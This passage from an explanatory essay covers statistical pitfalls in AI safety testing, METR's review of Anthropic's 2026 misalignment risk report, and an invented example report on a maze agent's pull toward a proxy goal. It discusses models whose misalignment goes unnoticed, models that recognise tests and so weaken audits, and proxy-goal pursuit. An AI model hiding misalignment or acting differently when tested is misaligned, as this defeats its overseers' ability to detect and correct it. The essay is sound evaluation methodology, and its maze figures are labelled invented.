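Trying many cut-offs creates the same problem. Pollanen's remedy is to fix a shortlist of rules before looking at the validation data, then divide the permitted error among them. With 20 rules on the shortlist and the same 99% target as before, the developer would need about 221,000 flawed models with known labels. That figure assumes that the chosen rule clears none of the flawed models and that the developer has already shown the rule keeps at least 30% of good models. Pollanen also warns that checking an ordinary bound repeatedly as results come in invalidates the guarantee, so a tester who keeps adding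 trials until the result looks clean can't validly report the bound as though the number of trials had been fixed from the start.

### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

Developers face these problems when they argue that a model is safe to use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It said the models were very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Its four arguments for this were based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training, and the alignment assessment.

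Each of the four alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on how independent the four are. For example, if past and present audits miss the same problems, experience with earlier models and the current alignment assessment could both be falsely reassuring.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind closest to a latent attraction to a proxy goal. It argues that the expected harm is low. It lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

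Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

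This is a sensible way to treat a clean result when the tests' catch rate is unknown. The argument from limited capability doesn't depend on how well the alignment tests work, so it can support the conclusion even if they miss a lot. But that argument will become weaker as models improve, and the conclusion will then depend more on the tests. METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in March, in a review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. The disagreement was mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested may have reduced.

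The October review also shows why access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though according to METR it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

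### A model report

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so safety standards can't rest on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. A report on latent pull should therefore give the counts and list what the tester didn't try. In the following invented example, a maze agent had usually found cheese on a dish during training.

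| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | One maze agent from one training run. It reached the cheese in 496 of 500 ordinary mazes. |
| Suspected proxies | We listed 12 and tested the 5 that we ranked highest. |
| Distractor probes | With the dish and the cheese equally far away, the agent went to the dish first in 41 of 400 mazes. It went to a neutral bowl first in 13 of another 400. The difference is 7 percentage points, with an interval of 2.5 to 11.5 after correction for five proxies. |
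| Other proxies | The other four differed from their neutral objects by 1 point or less. The data still allow pulls of up to about 4 points. |
| Capability check | With neither dish nor bowl in the maze, the agent reached the cheese in 391 of 400 mazes. |
| Edits | Moving only the dish changed the agent's first destination in 18 of 200 matched pairs. Moving only the bowl changed it in 4 of 200. |
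| Lures | We saw no unexpected behaviour in 300 runs, which covered 10 unfamiliar layouts with 30 runs each. The runs within a layout are not independent, so we don't claim a 1% bound. |
| Internal readings | We used a probe for the dish's position to choose layouts for the confirmation. We do not count its output as evidence of a pull. |
| Confirmation | In fresh mazes, with the scoring rule fixed beforehand, the agent went to the dish first in 37 of 400 and to the bowl first in 12 of 400. |
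| Accuracy of the distractor probe | It flagged 31 of 40 agents that we had trained to have a similar pull toward the dish, and 3 of 40 agents without one. The 95% intervals are about 62% to 88% and 3% to 20%. We have no such figures for the other proxies. |
| Left untested | We did not test the other 7 proxies on our list, mazes with several dishes, agents from other random seeds, or this agent after further training. |
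| Conclusion | The agent has a modest pull toward the dish when the dish is as close as the cheese. We did not find a pull toward the other four proxies, but we can't rule out a small one. |
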